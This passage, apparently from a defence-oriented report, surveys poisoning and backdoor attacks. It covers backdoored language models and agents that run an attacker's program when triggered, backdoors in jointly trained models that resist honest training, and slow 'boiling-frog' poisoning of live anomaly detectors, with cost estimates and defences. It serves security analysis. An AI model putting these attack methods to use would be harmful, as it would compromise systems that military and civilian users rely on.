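Souly and colleagues tried a simulated form of safety training on their language-switching backdoor, fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In Pythia, 2,000 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 brought it below 30%. These results are encouraging for developers, but the examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to include them.

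Two teams studied the question in 2026 with more realistic behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models to operate a computer by typing commands, and planted a backdoor that made them download and run a program from the attacker's server. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger.

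| Study | Planted behaviour | Largest model | Poisoned share of tokens | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 7 billion | 0.001% | Clearly persists |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests after a trigger | 7 billion | 0.1% | None measurable |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's program, ordinary words as trigger | 4 billion | 0.1% | Succeeds on 92.7% of prompts |
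| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's program, rare string as trigger | 4 billion | 0.1% | Succeeds on 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's program, rare string as trigger | 4 billion | 0.0005% | Succeeds on 1.4% of prompts |
| Graf and colleagues | Favouring one company | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | Bias falls from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points |

Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one worked. With a single attempt, the success rate falls from 92.7% to 50.9%. The models had also gone through reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, which made little difference to the stronger backdoor.

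The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The ordinary-word attack succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts when the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, but on 92.7% when they described the rule in plain prose, for example in a note about a software change. The team suggests that post-training overwrites a habitual response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

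The two 2026 studies differ on the effect of model size. In Hu's experiments, the ordinary-word backdoor strengthened with scale, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, larger models lost more of the bias. At the 0.1% level, fine-tuning left about 40% of the bias in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in the two largest. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers everyday questions but has little effect on its response to a rarely used trigger. But Zhang's product preferences, like Graf's bias, had no trigger, and they survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Neither 2026 team trained a model as large as the 13-billion-parameter one in the 250-document study, so their results cannot show whether the near-constant number of documents holds for larger models.

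### Getting 250 documents into the training data

The figure of 250 counts only the documents that the model trains on. Graf and colleagues estimated how many an attacker would have to post for 250 to end up in the training data, assuming the attacker posts them as comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities: that a page has a comment section (3.4%), that the comment remains after a program extracts the page's text (71.9%), and that the page passes the developer's quality filters (5.5%).

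0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the training data takes about 190,000 attempts. The team simulated the process without posting on real sites and used the filters of one open project, so a commercial developer's figure could be quite different. Their comments averaged under 40 words, much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment.

Some developers have another model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf's tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of the slanted claims survived. Anthropic says that access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents does, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make it longer. A state that publishes its own websites doesn't depend on comment sections, but its pages still have to pass the filters.

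### What carries over to a defence model

If a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of documents, a large training dataset gives little protection to a defence ministry that adopts a commercial model. Standard tests also do little to reveal the backdoor. The poisoned Pythia model scored about the same as the original on ordinary benchmarks, and Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

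The figure of 250 carries over less well, because the attack only had to make the model produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to implant. Hu's smallest attack used 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 long ones. In a single training run with that amount of poison, the finished model ran the attacker's program on 1.4% of prompts. The 92.7% result took about 500,000 documents. A backdoor that quietly changed an intelligence summary might be harder still to implant, and none of these experiments tested one.

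Gibberish is also of limited military use, because an analyst would see at once that something was wrong and could switch to another tool. An enemy might still cause a nuisance by putting the trigger in documents it expected the model to read, since the model could not then summarise them.

Hu's ordinary-word trigger is more worrying for a military user. It consisted of file paths containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type during normal work. The backdoor responded equally well to paths that were not in the poisoned documents. An attacker who used the name of a military unit or a weapon in the same way would not need to get anything into the ministry's network after the model was installed. However, the attacker could not choose when the backdoor went off, or stop it by withholding the trigger.

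The ministry's own fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor, but that depends partly on the method. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA, a very common method that takes less compute, keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that LoRA removes less of a backdoor than full fine-tuning does. A ministry that uses LoRA to adapt a model to its own vocabulary and documents may therefore leave most of a backdoor from the developer's model in place.

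A model may retain what it learned from the poisoned documents even after the misbehaviour stops. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of them lasted much longer. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), models lost the ability to recall certain facts during fine-tuning, then recovered it as fine-tuning continued, without seeing those facts again. Neither study involved backdoors. If backdoors behave the same way, a known trigger that no longer works when a ministry tests it could work again after the next routine update.

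## After the attacker leaves a jointly trained model

The language-model backdoors in the previous section began to fade when researchers switched to clean text. In federated learning this happens unintentionally, because the honest participants keep training the shared model after the attacker leaves, and their updates can overwrite the backdoor. In published experiments, overwriting it has taken from a few rounds to more than 1,000. One 2026 study reports that occasional injection leaves a longer-lasting backdoor than constant injection, although its own tables only weakly support this. If the finding holds, it would favour a patient attacker.

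### A round of joint training

Imagine four allies who each have drone footage of vehicles and will not show it to one another. In round t, each ally k trains a copy of the shared model w_t on its own footage and sends the server its update Δ_k, the list of changes to the weights. The server adds the average change to the shared model:

w_{t+1} = w_t + η Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k

This is the weighted average described earlier, with a server step size η added. The fraction n_k / n is ally k's share of the training examples. If η = 1 and four allies hold equal amounts of footage, the shared weight rises by 0.2 when one ally raises its copy by 0.8 and the others leave theirs unchanged.

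The server cannot recover the labels from an update, because each number in it combines the effects of all the pictures an ally trained on. Comparing the allies' updates has limited value because honest updates also differ. An ally that films ports at night will send a different update from one that films desert roads by day. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. This protects each ally's data better but prevents the server from checking individual updates.

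A hostile participant receives the new model every round, so it can test directly whether its backdoor works. It loses that access if it leaves the group, but it could instead stop poisoning and stay on as an apparently honest member.

An attacker who cannot control an ally's computers might still corrupt its stored footage. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, class this as an "offline" attack because the attacker acts only once, before training starts. The ally then unknowingly trains on the corrupted footage in round after round, so a one-time injection into its archive can act as continuous injection into the shared model until the ally cleans the archive or leaves the joint training. The experiments below measure what happens after the poisoned updates stop.

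### Why honest updates overwrite some weights and not others

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the Zhang group that studied pretraining) explains why backdoors fade using one that depends on a single weight. The attacker raises this weight and leaves. The honest participants keep training the model on their own data, and if their task uses the same weight, one of their updates may lower it and erase the backdoor. The chance that the backdoor remains shrinks with every round.

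To put numbers on this, suppose that the chance of erasure is p in each round. The backdoor then survives t rounds with probability

(1 − p)^t

If each round of honest training has a 6% chance of removing the backdoor, the backdoor has about an even chance of surviving 11 rounds, or 67 rounds if the chance of removal is 1%. A real backdoor is spread over many weights and usually fades gradually, but its survival still depends on how much honest training changes those weights.

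In a typical round of honest training, a small share of the weights accounts for most of the change. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack, Neurotoxin, that places the backdoor in the other weights, which honest participants rarely change much.

They measured the result by its lifespan. If T is the last round with a poisoned update and κ is a chosen threshold, usually 50%, the lifespan is

L(κ) = max { t : ASR(w_{T+t}) > κ }

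or the number of rounds after T until the attack success rate is above κ for the last time. When success falls steadily, this is also about when it first drops below κ. When success fluctuates, the two can be far apart.

In their best-known test, a model learned to predict the next word in Reddit comments, and the backdoor made it complete certain phrases with insults. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds, and the backdoor stopped working after 24. A backdoor placed in weights that training rarely changed stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and still worked occasionally after 170.

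The gap was wider for common triggers. Shortening the trigger from a three-word phrase to a single common word cut the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 32, but Neurotoxin's only from 123 to 122. Honest participants often use common words, so their training keeps changing the weights that process those words. A military backdoor that responds to something every ally films, such as a standard truck, would probably be harder to sustain for the same reason.

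Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, attribute the fading to the content of the honest participants' pictures. One of their backdoors made a model label cars as birds if there was a striped wall behind them. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary car pictures from the honest participants' data, and faded sooner when they removed bird pictures. Ordinary car pictures look like the poisoned ones but have the correct label, so training on them weakens the backdoor. Bird pictures have the label the attacker gave the cars, so training on them helps preserve it. In the Warrior example, allies with many pictures of ordinary Warriors would weaken the backdoor, while allies with many pictures of Challengers would help preserve it. If only the hostile ally had footage of Warriors, little in the others' data would correct the error.

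### Lifespans differ widely

*Neurotoxin*'s 11 and 67 rounds come from one task and do not apply to other tasks. The table gives lifespans at the 50% threshold, including some from *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested many attacks under the same conditions. In those tests, the attacker controlled 10% of the participants, the server chose participants at random, and training continued for 300 rounds after the attack.

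| Study | Task | Backdoor | Lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Predicting words | Ordinary | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Predicting words | Neurotoxin | 67 |
| Dai and Li | Classifying photographs (100 classes) | Ordinary | 133 |
| Dai and Li | Classifying photographs (100 classes) | Neurotoxin | 112 |
| Dai and Li | Classifying photographs (100 classes) | Chameleon | 661 |
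| Dao and colleagues | Classifying photographs (10 classes) | Fixed patch | 263 |
| Dao and colleagues | Reading handwriting | Fixed patch | 48 |

In Dai and Li's photograph test, Neurotoxin faded slightly sooner than the ordinary backdoor. How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the model's design. When Dai and Li moved from an 18-layer network to a 34-layer one, the time that Neurotoxin kept the car backdoor above 40% fell from 221 rounds to 7. For their own attack, which trains the model to represent poisoned cars more like birds than like other cars, it fell from 1,120 rounds to 567. An attacker who tested a backdoor on a substitute model with a different number of layers could badly misjudge how long it would last.

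Many studies do not measure how long a backdoor lasts after the attackers leave. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several participants at once and found that 12 reported no period without attackers. The review calls success during an attack "exposure" because it does not show whether the backdoor persists.

Rounds also have no fixed length. If four allies exchanged updates weekly, 67 rounds would take more than a year, but if they exchanged them hourly, 67 rounds would take less than three days. A copy of the model installed in a vehicle keeps any backdoor present at installation, so an attacker who knew the installation date would need the backdoor to last only until then.

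### Sparse and continuous injection in a surveillance model

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares one-time and continuous injection in a setting fairly similar to that of the four allies. Four simulated agencies jointly train a model to flag incidents such as assaults, robberies and accidents in surveillance video. The researchers used 1,900 real videos, half of which show an incident, and assigned each agency the kinds of incident it would normally handle.

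The attacker controls the agency with the most data. To make the shared model overlook incidents in the dark, the attacker labels incidents filmed in low light as normal and, much as in Neurotoxin, confines the poisoned changes to the weights that change least. Darkness is the trigger, so nobody has to place one in front of a camera, but the attacker also cannot end the effect by withholding the trigger, because it gets dark every night.

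The attack began in round 50 of 1,000 and lasted about 30 rounds. In the continuous version the agency sent poisoned updates throughout, and in the sparse version only intermittently. The team tried both with plain averaging (FedAvg) and with FedProx, a method that discourages each participant's model from moving far from the shared one. They also tested five values, from 0.05 to 0.25, for the share of weights the attacker changed, and ran each of the 20 combinations five times. Backdoor accuracy is the share of low-light incidents that the model labels as normal. The figures below are averages over the five values for the share of weights changed.

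| | Sparse, FedAvg | Continuous, FedAvg | Sparse, FedProx | Continuous, FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak backdoor accuracy (%) | 56.7 | 77.1 | 54.2 | 72.6 |
| Loss of clean accuracy (points) | 1.66 | 7.51 | 1.03 | 4.23 |
| Rounds until backdoor accuracy settled below 25% | 120 | 82 | 119 | 136 |
| Total rounds above 25% after the attack | 336 | 301 | 308 | 316 |
| Total rounds above 50% after the attack | 2.6 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 5.8 |

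Continuous injection produced a stronger backdoor but made the attack easier to notice. Clean accuracy normally fluctuated by 2–3 points between rounds, so if the server tested each new model, the 7.51-point loss from continuous injection would stand out, while the 1.66-point loss from sparse injection would not. With plain averaging, the loss from continuous injection exceeded 5 points at every share of weights, and the loss from sparse injection never did.

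Kaur and colleagues conclude that continuous poisoning creates a strong backdoor that erodes quickly, while gradual poisoning creates one that better resists dilution. The evidence for this difference in persistence comes mainly from one setting, plain averaging with the smallest share of weights. There, backdoor accuracy took 250 rounds to settle below 25% after sparse injection and 53 rounds after continuous injection.

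### Does sparse injection really last longer?

In the other settings, sparse injection's advantage mostly disappears. Excluding the setting with the smallest share of weights, its effects last an average of 88 rounds under FedAvg, compared with 89 for continuous injection. Under FedProx, the effects of continuous injection last longer on average.

Even in the setting with the largest gap, the measure is hard to interpret. After continuous injection stopped, backdoor accuracy settled below 25% after 53 rounds of clean training, yet it was above 25% in 290 rounds altogether. At least 237 of those rounds must have come after it had supposedly settled, presumably because the 53-round figure comes from a smoothed or averaged curve. Backdoor accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so if it hovered just below 25%, it would rise above that threshold repeatedly. At a threshold of 20%,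 neither version settled in the 919 rounds that followed the attack.

It is also unclear how much of this long tail is due to the backdoor. An unpoisoned model will miss some incidents in dark footage, and the study's tables do not give that number. If it normally misses about 20%, a 25% threshold would mostly measure ordinary mistakes. The results are consistent with this, since both kinds of attack ended in much the same range regardless of the share of weights the attacker had changed. At 50%, the threshold that most other studies use, continuous injection did slightly better, but neither backdoor stayed above it for more than ten rounds.

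The experiment was also small. Its test set has 190 incidents, only some of them in low light. If 40 were in low light, a single video would change backdoor accuracy by 2.5 points. The experiment used one trigger and one compromised agency, which held 38% of the agencies' videos. The agencies trained on lists of 1,024 numbers that an existing network had computed from the videos, not on the videos themselves. Allies training a full video model would change far more weights, and *Chameleon* shows how much a backdoor's lifespan can depend on the model.

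Lian and colleagues' experiments suggest that more injections make a backdoor last longer. In one test on photographs, four attackers each sent one amplified update. After 100 clean rounds, their backdoor's success rate was 22.8 points higher than that of a single attacker who had injected once. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the group's rate, so most of the benefit came from the number of injections. This does not directly contradict Kaur and colleagues, because going from one injection to four is different from going from intermittent to constant injection. But it gives no reason to expect that fewer injections would make a backdoor last longer.

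A brief attack can have a lasting effect if enough participants join in. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 14 of 100 participants each sent one poisoned update. After 120 clean rounds, the backdoor still worked on 57.8% of traffic signs and 99.5% of handwritten digits. An alliance of four or five members is too small to include 14 hostile participants, but a network of several hundred drones could.

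An attacker who stays in the group can also pause the attack and resume it later. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) tested a network without a central server, in which participants pass models directly to their neighbours. When the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, the backdoor's success rate fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds, and it recovered quickly once the attacker resumed. Occasional injections might therefore be enough to maintain a backdoor, whether or not sparse injection itself makes the backdoor more durable.

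### A backdoor that outlasted 1,000 clean rounds

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested a much longer attack than the one on the surveillance model. Hostile participants helped train an image classifier for 400 rounds and were then removed. Backdoor accuracy stayed high for more than 1,000 further rounds, although the server was using FLAME, a defence that filters out suspicious updates, limits the size of the rest and adds noise. An ordinary backdoor and Neurotoxin both declined gradually under the same conditions.

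The trigger probably made more difference than the length of the attack. The attackers kept adjusting it during training, rather than using a fixed patch, so that the model's responses to triggered and clean pictures would differ as much as possible. Honest training then interferes less with the backdoor, because the model has learned it almost as a separate task.

Such triggers complicate the measurement, however. Dao and colleagues found that similar optimised triggers, from an attack named IBA, could fool a classifier up to 60% of the time before anyone had poisoned it. Part of their effect is evasion, which means deceiving a finished model, and honest training probably would not remove that part. Wang and colleagues designed their trigger to do more than push a picture across the boundary between two classes. Separating the effect of evasion from that of poisoning would require testing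 the same trigger on a model that had never been attacked.

The trigger is also a subtle digital change to the image, of a kind the TNO team considered unrealistic on a battlefield. Wang and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that honest training will always clean a shared model, but it does not show that a trigger such as a painted mark or a dark street would work as well for as long.

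### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think this exaggerates the danger. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a model on digits written by 3,383 people and tested a backdoor that made it read certain people's sevens as ones. The attack was much less effective when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of the participants, and honest participants who held correctly labelled examples of the same sevens also weakened it.

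A simple limit on the size of updates helped as well. The server measures the size ‖Δ‖ of each update, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and shrinks any update larger than a limit M:

Δ_limited = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

An attacker usually has to amplify its update to outweigh the honest participants in the average. Most honest updates had a size below 2, and limiting updates to a size of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even with an attacker present in every round.

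Shejwalkar and colleagues add that many studies assume far too many hostile participants. If 25% of the users of a phone keyboard with a billion users were hostile, the attacker would need 250 million hijacked phones. They consider 0.1% realistic for an attacker who can only corrupt data, and 0.01% for one who controls the updates. For groups of up to 100 organisations, the arrangement most like an alliance, they found that corrupting data had no effect even when the server simply averaged the updates. They think attackers are unlikely to gain control of the updates there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

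Zhang and colleagues reply that this work mainly concerns indiscriminate poisoning, while a backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour on a few inputs. They limited the size of updates in all their experiments, and their backdoors still took hold. In the largest experiment, they poisoned 150 of 300,000 updates (0.05%), and Neurotoxin had a lifespan of 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary backdoor. That share is five times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for an attacker who controls updates, the kind of attacker Neurotoxin requires.

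Later tests of size limits give mixed results. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a limit cut Neurotoxin's success from 95% to 10%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, but cut Chameleon's only from 97% to 95%. According to *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a limit reduced backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26% on photographs but left it at 60–70% on Reddit text. Adding random noise to the updates can help further, and in the team's own test it shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41. However, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reported that limits and noise strong enough to stop its attack also made the model much worse at its main task.

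The argument about realistic numbers of compromised participants is much weaker for an alliance. One compromised member out of four is 25% of the participants, and the server uses every member's update in every round. The risk then depends on how hard it would be to compromise one member. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that criminals who control many phones could make more money from fraud than from poisoning a keyboard. A foreign intelligence service with access to an ally's training computers would have different priorities, and a contract would not stop it. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that corrupted data had no effect in small groups, which is more reassuring, but this finding applies to indiscriminate poisoning and not to backdoors.

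### Speeding up the forgetting

The server's operator can influence how quickly a backdoor fades. Dao and colleagues found that with a large step size η, the model learned a backdoor faster but also forgot it faster once the attack stopped. With η = 0.1, the model took longer to learn the backdoor and retained it longer. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6. An operator who had just expelled a hostile member could presumably raise η temporarily to speed up recovery, although no experiment here tested that.

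The averaging method also affects the attack, sometimes in unexpected ways. In the same tests, replacing the plain average with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values for each weight, raised a fixed patch's success rate during the attack from 58% to 83%, but cut its lifespan after the attacker left from 263 rounds to 20.

For backdoors that do not fade, Wang and colleagues suggest that the server keep copies of earlier versions of the model. If the operator later identifies a hostile participant, it can use these copies to remove the effect of that participant's updates. Preliminary tests were encouraging, but storing the copies and recomputing the model take a lot of storage and computation. The simplest version is to restore the last model from before the attack, which also discards everything the model has learned from honest allies since. The operator must know when the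 attack began, which may be hard to determine if the attack is sparse and lowers accuracy by less than 2 points.

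## Continuous poisoning of a detector that learns from live data

In joint training, the attacker has to control a member of the group. Other systems learn directly from sensor or network data, some of which an enemy can supply from outside. Many of these systems do not train on data that look abnormal, but an attacker can send data that are only slightly unusual, so that each batch changes what counts as normal for the next. A learner that forgets old data is easier to corrupt this way. It also recovers sooner once the attacker stops, unless it has shifted so far that it rejects the clean data that would correct it.

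A simple detector shows how this works. Imagine a station that monitors a shipping lane and records each vessel as a point x, whose coordinates are measurements such as speed and engine noise. The detector stores a centre c, the average of past points, and raises an alarm when

‖x − c‖ > r

where ‖x − c‖ is the distance from the point to the centre and r is a fixed radius. It recalculates c after every vessel it accepts and learns nothing from those it flags. Engineers have used detectors of this type to find network intrusions and to analyse vibration in jet engines.

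### The boiling-frog attack on a network monitor

The best-known attack of this kind is called Boiling Frog, after the folk tale that a frog will not notice water heating slowly. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested it in *ANTIDOTE* against a detector for Abilene, an American research network. The detector looked for floods of traffic meant to knock a victim offline. It recorded the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes and retrained each week on the previous week's data, leaving out anything it had flagged.

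Its method, principal component analysis, finds the few patterns of joint variation that account for most of the traffic. The detector splits each measurement y into a part that these patterns explain and a remainder y_a, and raises an alarm when

‖y_a‖² > Q

where Q is a threshold set from the training data. An attacker who plans to flood one route first adds junk traffic, called chaff, to that route in varying amounts. The detector then learns large swings on that route as a normal pattern, and a later flood leaves only a small remainder.

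The detector missed 3.67% of floods without poisoning. A single week of chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by 10% increased this to 28%. In the boiling-frog version, the attacker added a little more chaff every week. After three weeks, the detector missed half of all floods when traffic grew by 5% a week, and more than 70% when it grew by 15% a week.

Leaving out flagged data did little to stop this. At growth rates of up to 5%, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15% it rejected more at first, but after a month the share had also fallen to about 5%, because the detector had learned from enough chaff to accept most of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later paper by some of the same researchers, concludes that repeated retraining can turn a weak attack into a much stronger one.

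The slow attack did not save much traffic. Three weeks of 5% growth add up to about 16%, while an attacker who did everything in one week needed about 18% for the same result. The main advantage of the slow attack is that traffic changes little from one week to the next.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested these slow attacks on simulated traffic with no long-term trend, because the real traffic changed too much over six months for the detector to work consistently even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic should have been an easy case for the detector. Real traffic might help the attacker by hiding the chaff, or it might disrupt the attacker's planned schedule.

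### How many poisoned points it takes

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort such an attack takes against the simple detector with a centre and a radius. Suppose the enemy wants to bring a vessel through the shipping lane 4r from the original centre. The centre has to move d = 3r before the detector will accept the vessel. The best strategy is to send points exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. Each point pulls the centre, and with it the edge, towards the target.

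For now, assume that there is no clean traffic. If the detector started with n points and keeps every point it accepts, the k-th poisoned point moves the centre by about r/(n + k), because it is averaged with all the earlier ones. After i poisoned points the total shift is

d ≈ r/(n + 1) + r/(n + 2) + … + r/(n + i) ≈ r ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives

i ≈ n(e^(d/r) − 1)

If a detector never discards old data, the number of poisoned points an attacker needs grows exponentially with how far the attacker wants to move its model of normal data, a result that Kloft and Laskov credit to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. However, such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to real changes, which removes much of the benefit of learning from live data.

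If the detector instead forgets old points at rate 1/n, its update is

c ← c + (x − c)/n

Each poisoned point now moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so

i ≈ n · d/r

With n = 1,000 and d = 3r, the attacker needs about 19,000 accepted points against the detector that keeps all its data points and 3,000 against the one that discards old ones.

Replacing the most similar stored point with each new one preserves variety in the data, but it does not solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov found that the number of points an attacker had to inject under this rule still grew only in proportion to how far they wanted to shift the detector. When each point contained many measurements, the attack could progress even faster than under the simple forgetting rule.

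All of this assumes the attacker knows the centre and the radius. Kloft and Laskov consider this realistic for a network detector, because an attacker who can watch the same traffic can build a similar model. The radius of a military sensor's detector would probably be harder to learn, and a point outside it is wasted and sets off an alarm. A cautious attacker might therefore place points only halfway to where they think the edge is. If their estimate is right, r/2 replaces r in both formulas. The number of points needed doubles to 6,000 for the detector that forgets, and rises to about 400,000 for the one that keeps everything.

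### How clean traffic raises the cost

Ordinary vessels keep using the lane during the attack and pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the traffic and D the shift so far, measured in radii. For the detector that forgets, a poisoned point adds 1/n to D, and a clean point, which on average lies at the original centre, subtracts D/n. The average change per vessel is

ΔD = [ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

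The shift stops growing when the two effects balance, at

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 20% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by at most a quarter of a radius, and one with half the traffic can move it by at most one radius. As long as the detector accepts all the clean traffic, moving the centre three radii requires more than 75% of the traffic. An attacker with 80% reaches that distance after about 6,900 vessels, of which 5,500 are poisoned. If there were no clean traffic, it would take 3,000 poisoned vessels.

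This limit matters more for physical sensors than for computer networks. An attacker can easily send extra packets, but few navies could supply three-quarters of the vessels in a busy strait. In a minefield or a contested stretch of coast, however, most of what the sensor records may belong to the enemy.

Many attacks do not need such a large shift. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and tested 20 types of real attack. Most lay just outside the detector's boundary, by 0.06 to 0.18 radii, so an attacker would need only about 5–15% of the traffic to make the detector accept them. In simulations, the most distant attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%, closely matching the minimum of 15.2% that the formula predicted.

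### What happens when injection stops

Suppose first that the detector has no filter and learns from everything. Its update has the form

θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηx

where θ is the learned value, here the centre, x is the new data point and η is the rate of forgetting, equal to 1/n above. If clean points average zero, each one shrinks the remaining shift by a factor of 1 − η, so after t updates the shift is

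θ_t = (1 − η)^t · θ_0

It halves when (1 − η)^t = 1/2, which takes about 69 updates at η = 0.01 and about 690 at η = 0.001 (n = 1,000).

A detector that keeps every point recovers much more slowly, because the poison stays in the average and clean data can only dilute it. After the 19,000-point attack, it holds about 20,000 points, so it needs another 20,000 clean points to halve the shift.

The filter can make the corruption persist. Suppose that all normal vessels lie within r of the original centre. After a shift of 3r, even the nearest of them is at least 2r from the new centre. The detector flags them all, so the filter meant to keep out bad data excludes the normal data that would move the centre back.

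| | Keeps all points | Forgets at rate 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned points needed to move the centre by 3r, without clean traffic | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| Clean points needed to halve the shift, without a filter | 20,000 | 690 |
| Recovery with the filter, if normal data lie within r of the old centre | None | None |

Forgetting thus makes a detector quicker to corrupt and quicker to recover, but only if it still accepts the data that would correct it.

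Self-locking also weakens the protection that clean traffic gives during the attack. If normal vessels cluster tightly around the old centre, the detector rejects nearly all of them once the shift exceeds one radius, so they no longer pull the centre back. The attacker therefore needs slightly more than half of the traffic to push the centre past one radius, and can then continue to three radii without the 75% share that the formula requires.

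But a detector in this state raises an alarm for every ordinary vessel, and its operators would soon notice. Self-locking would therefore suit an attacker who wants to put the detector out of action more than one who wants to slip something past it. To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep the shift small enough that the detector still accepts most normal traffic, and a shift like that fades when injection stops. Maintaining it takes a constant share of the traffic,

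ν = D / (1 + D)

or about 15% for a shift of 0.18 radii. For this type of detector, a hidden effect therefore depends on continuous injection, while an effect that lasts without it is likely to be obvious.

### Learners fed by live traffic

More recent experiments show that some learners are far easier to corrupt than one that takes an average. *WAPP* (2026) tested a web firewall that learns from live requests and writes rules for what each field of a form may contain. The firewall learned its rules for the username field of a deliberately insecure practice website from 990 legitimate requests and a small number of malicious ones that had already got past the site's existing defences. When 0.2% of the requests were malicious (about two requests), the resulting rules let through an average of 17% of the test attacks. At 0.5% (about five requests) they let through half, and at 1% they let through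 all of them.

The probable reason is that the firewall did not average anything. With its safeguards off, a few malicious requests could add new characters to the list of permitted ones, and legitimate requests without those characters did not remove them. The rules blocked none of the legitimate test usernames, so an owner who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the attack.

When a neural network learns continuously, new training can overwrite useful knowledge as well as backdoors. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of old examples that the system mixes into every later round of training. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested what happens when an attacker corrupts this buffer. Their detector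 learned to recognise network attacks in four successive stages. With a clean buffer, its accuracy was 99.9%, while a model trained on each stage in turn without replay ended at 0.5%.

When the researchers changed the labels of stored examples, accuracy also fell to 0.5%, even at the smallest budget they tried, 1%. The attack in effect cancelled the benefit of having a buffer. An owner would easily notice such a large drop. A backdoor was much harder to notice, because the detector's overall accuracy stayed above 97% even though it misclassified 95–100% of the traffic that carried the trigger. The trigger was a particular timing between packets, which attackers can control by pacing their own transmissions.

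As with a corrupted archive in joint training, an attacker needs to poison the buffer only once, because the system replays the poisoned data at every update. The buffer lets a learner that would otherwise forget its old data keep some of it, including the poisoned data.

Not every detector that learns from live data is as easy to poison as those in the boiling-frog results. In *Can’t Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems that use an autoencoder, as the TNO team's image-screening program does. On data from an industrial plant, their poisoning methods failed to hide any of the ten relevant attacks. The study covered only one kind of network and one set of attacks.

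A drift detector, which raises an alarm when a model's errors change, might reveal poisoning. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested this with five streaming learners on traffic from household devices. Drift alarms almost never coincided with poisoned samples. However, they also reported no overlap in tests where every training sample had a false label and the detector did raise alarms, so it is unclear what their overlap figure measures. Several of their unpoisoned models also scored almost the same as always guessing the most common class would. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether drift detectors can reveal poisoning.

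### Do backdoors survive later tasks?

An attacker might instead poison a model once, before its owner adapts it to new tasks. Cui, Han and colleagues tested this on language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). The attacker planted a backdoor before releasing the model and had no access afterwards. The new owner fine-tuned the model first on clean examples of the task the backdoor targeted, then on unrelated tasks. Ordinary backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness, while those planted with P-Trojan, a method designed to make backdoors last, kept more than 99%.

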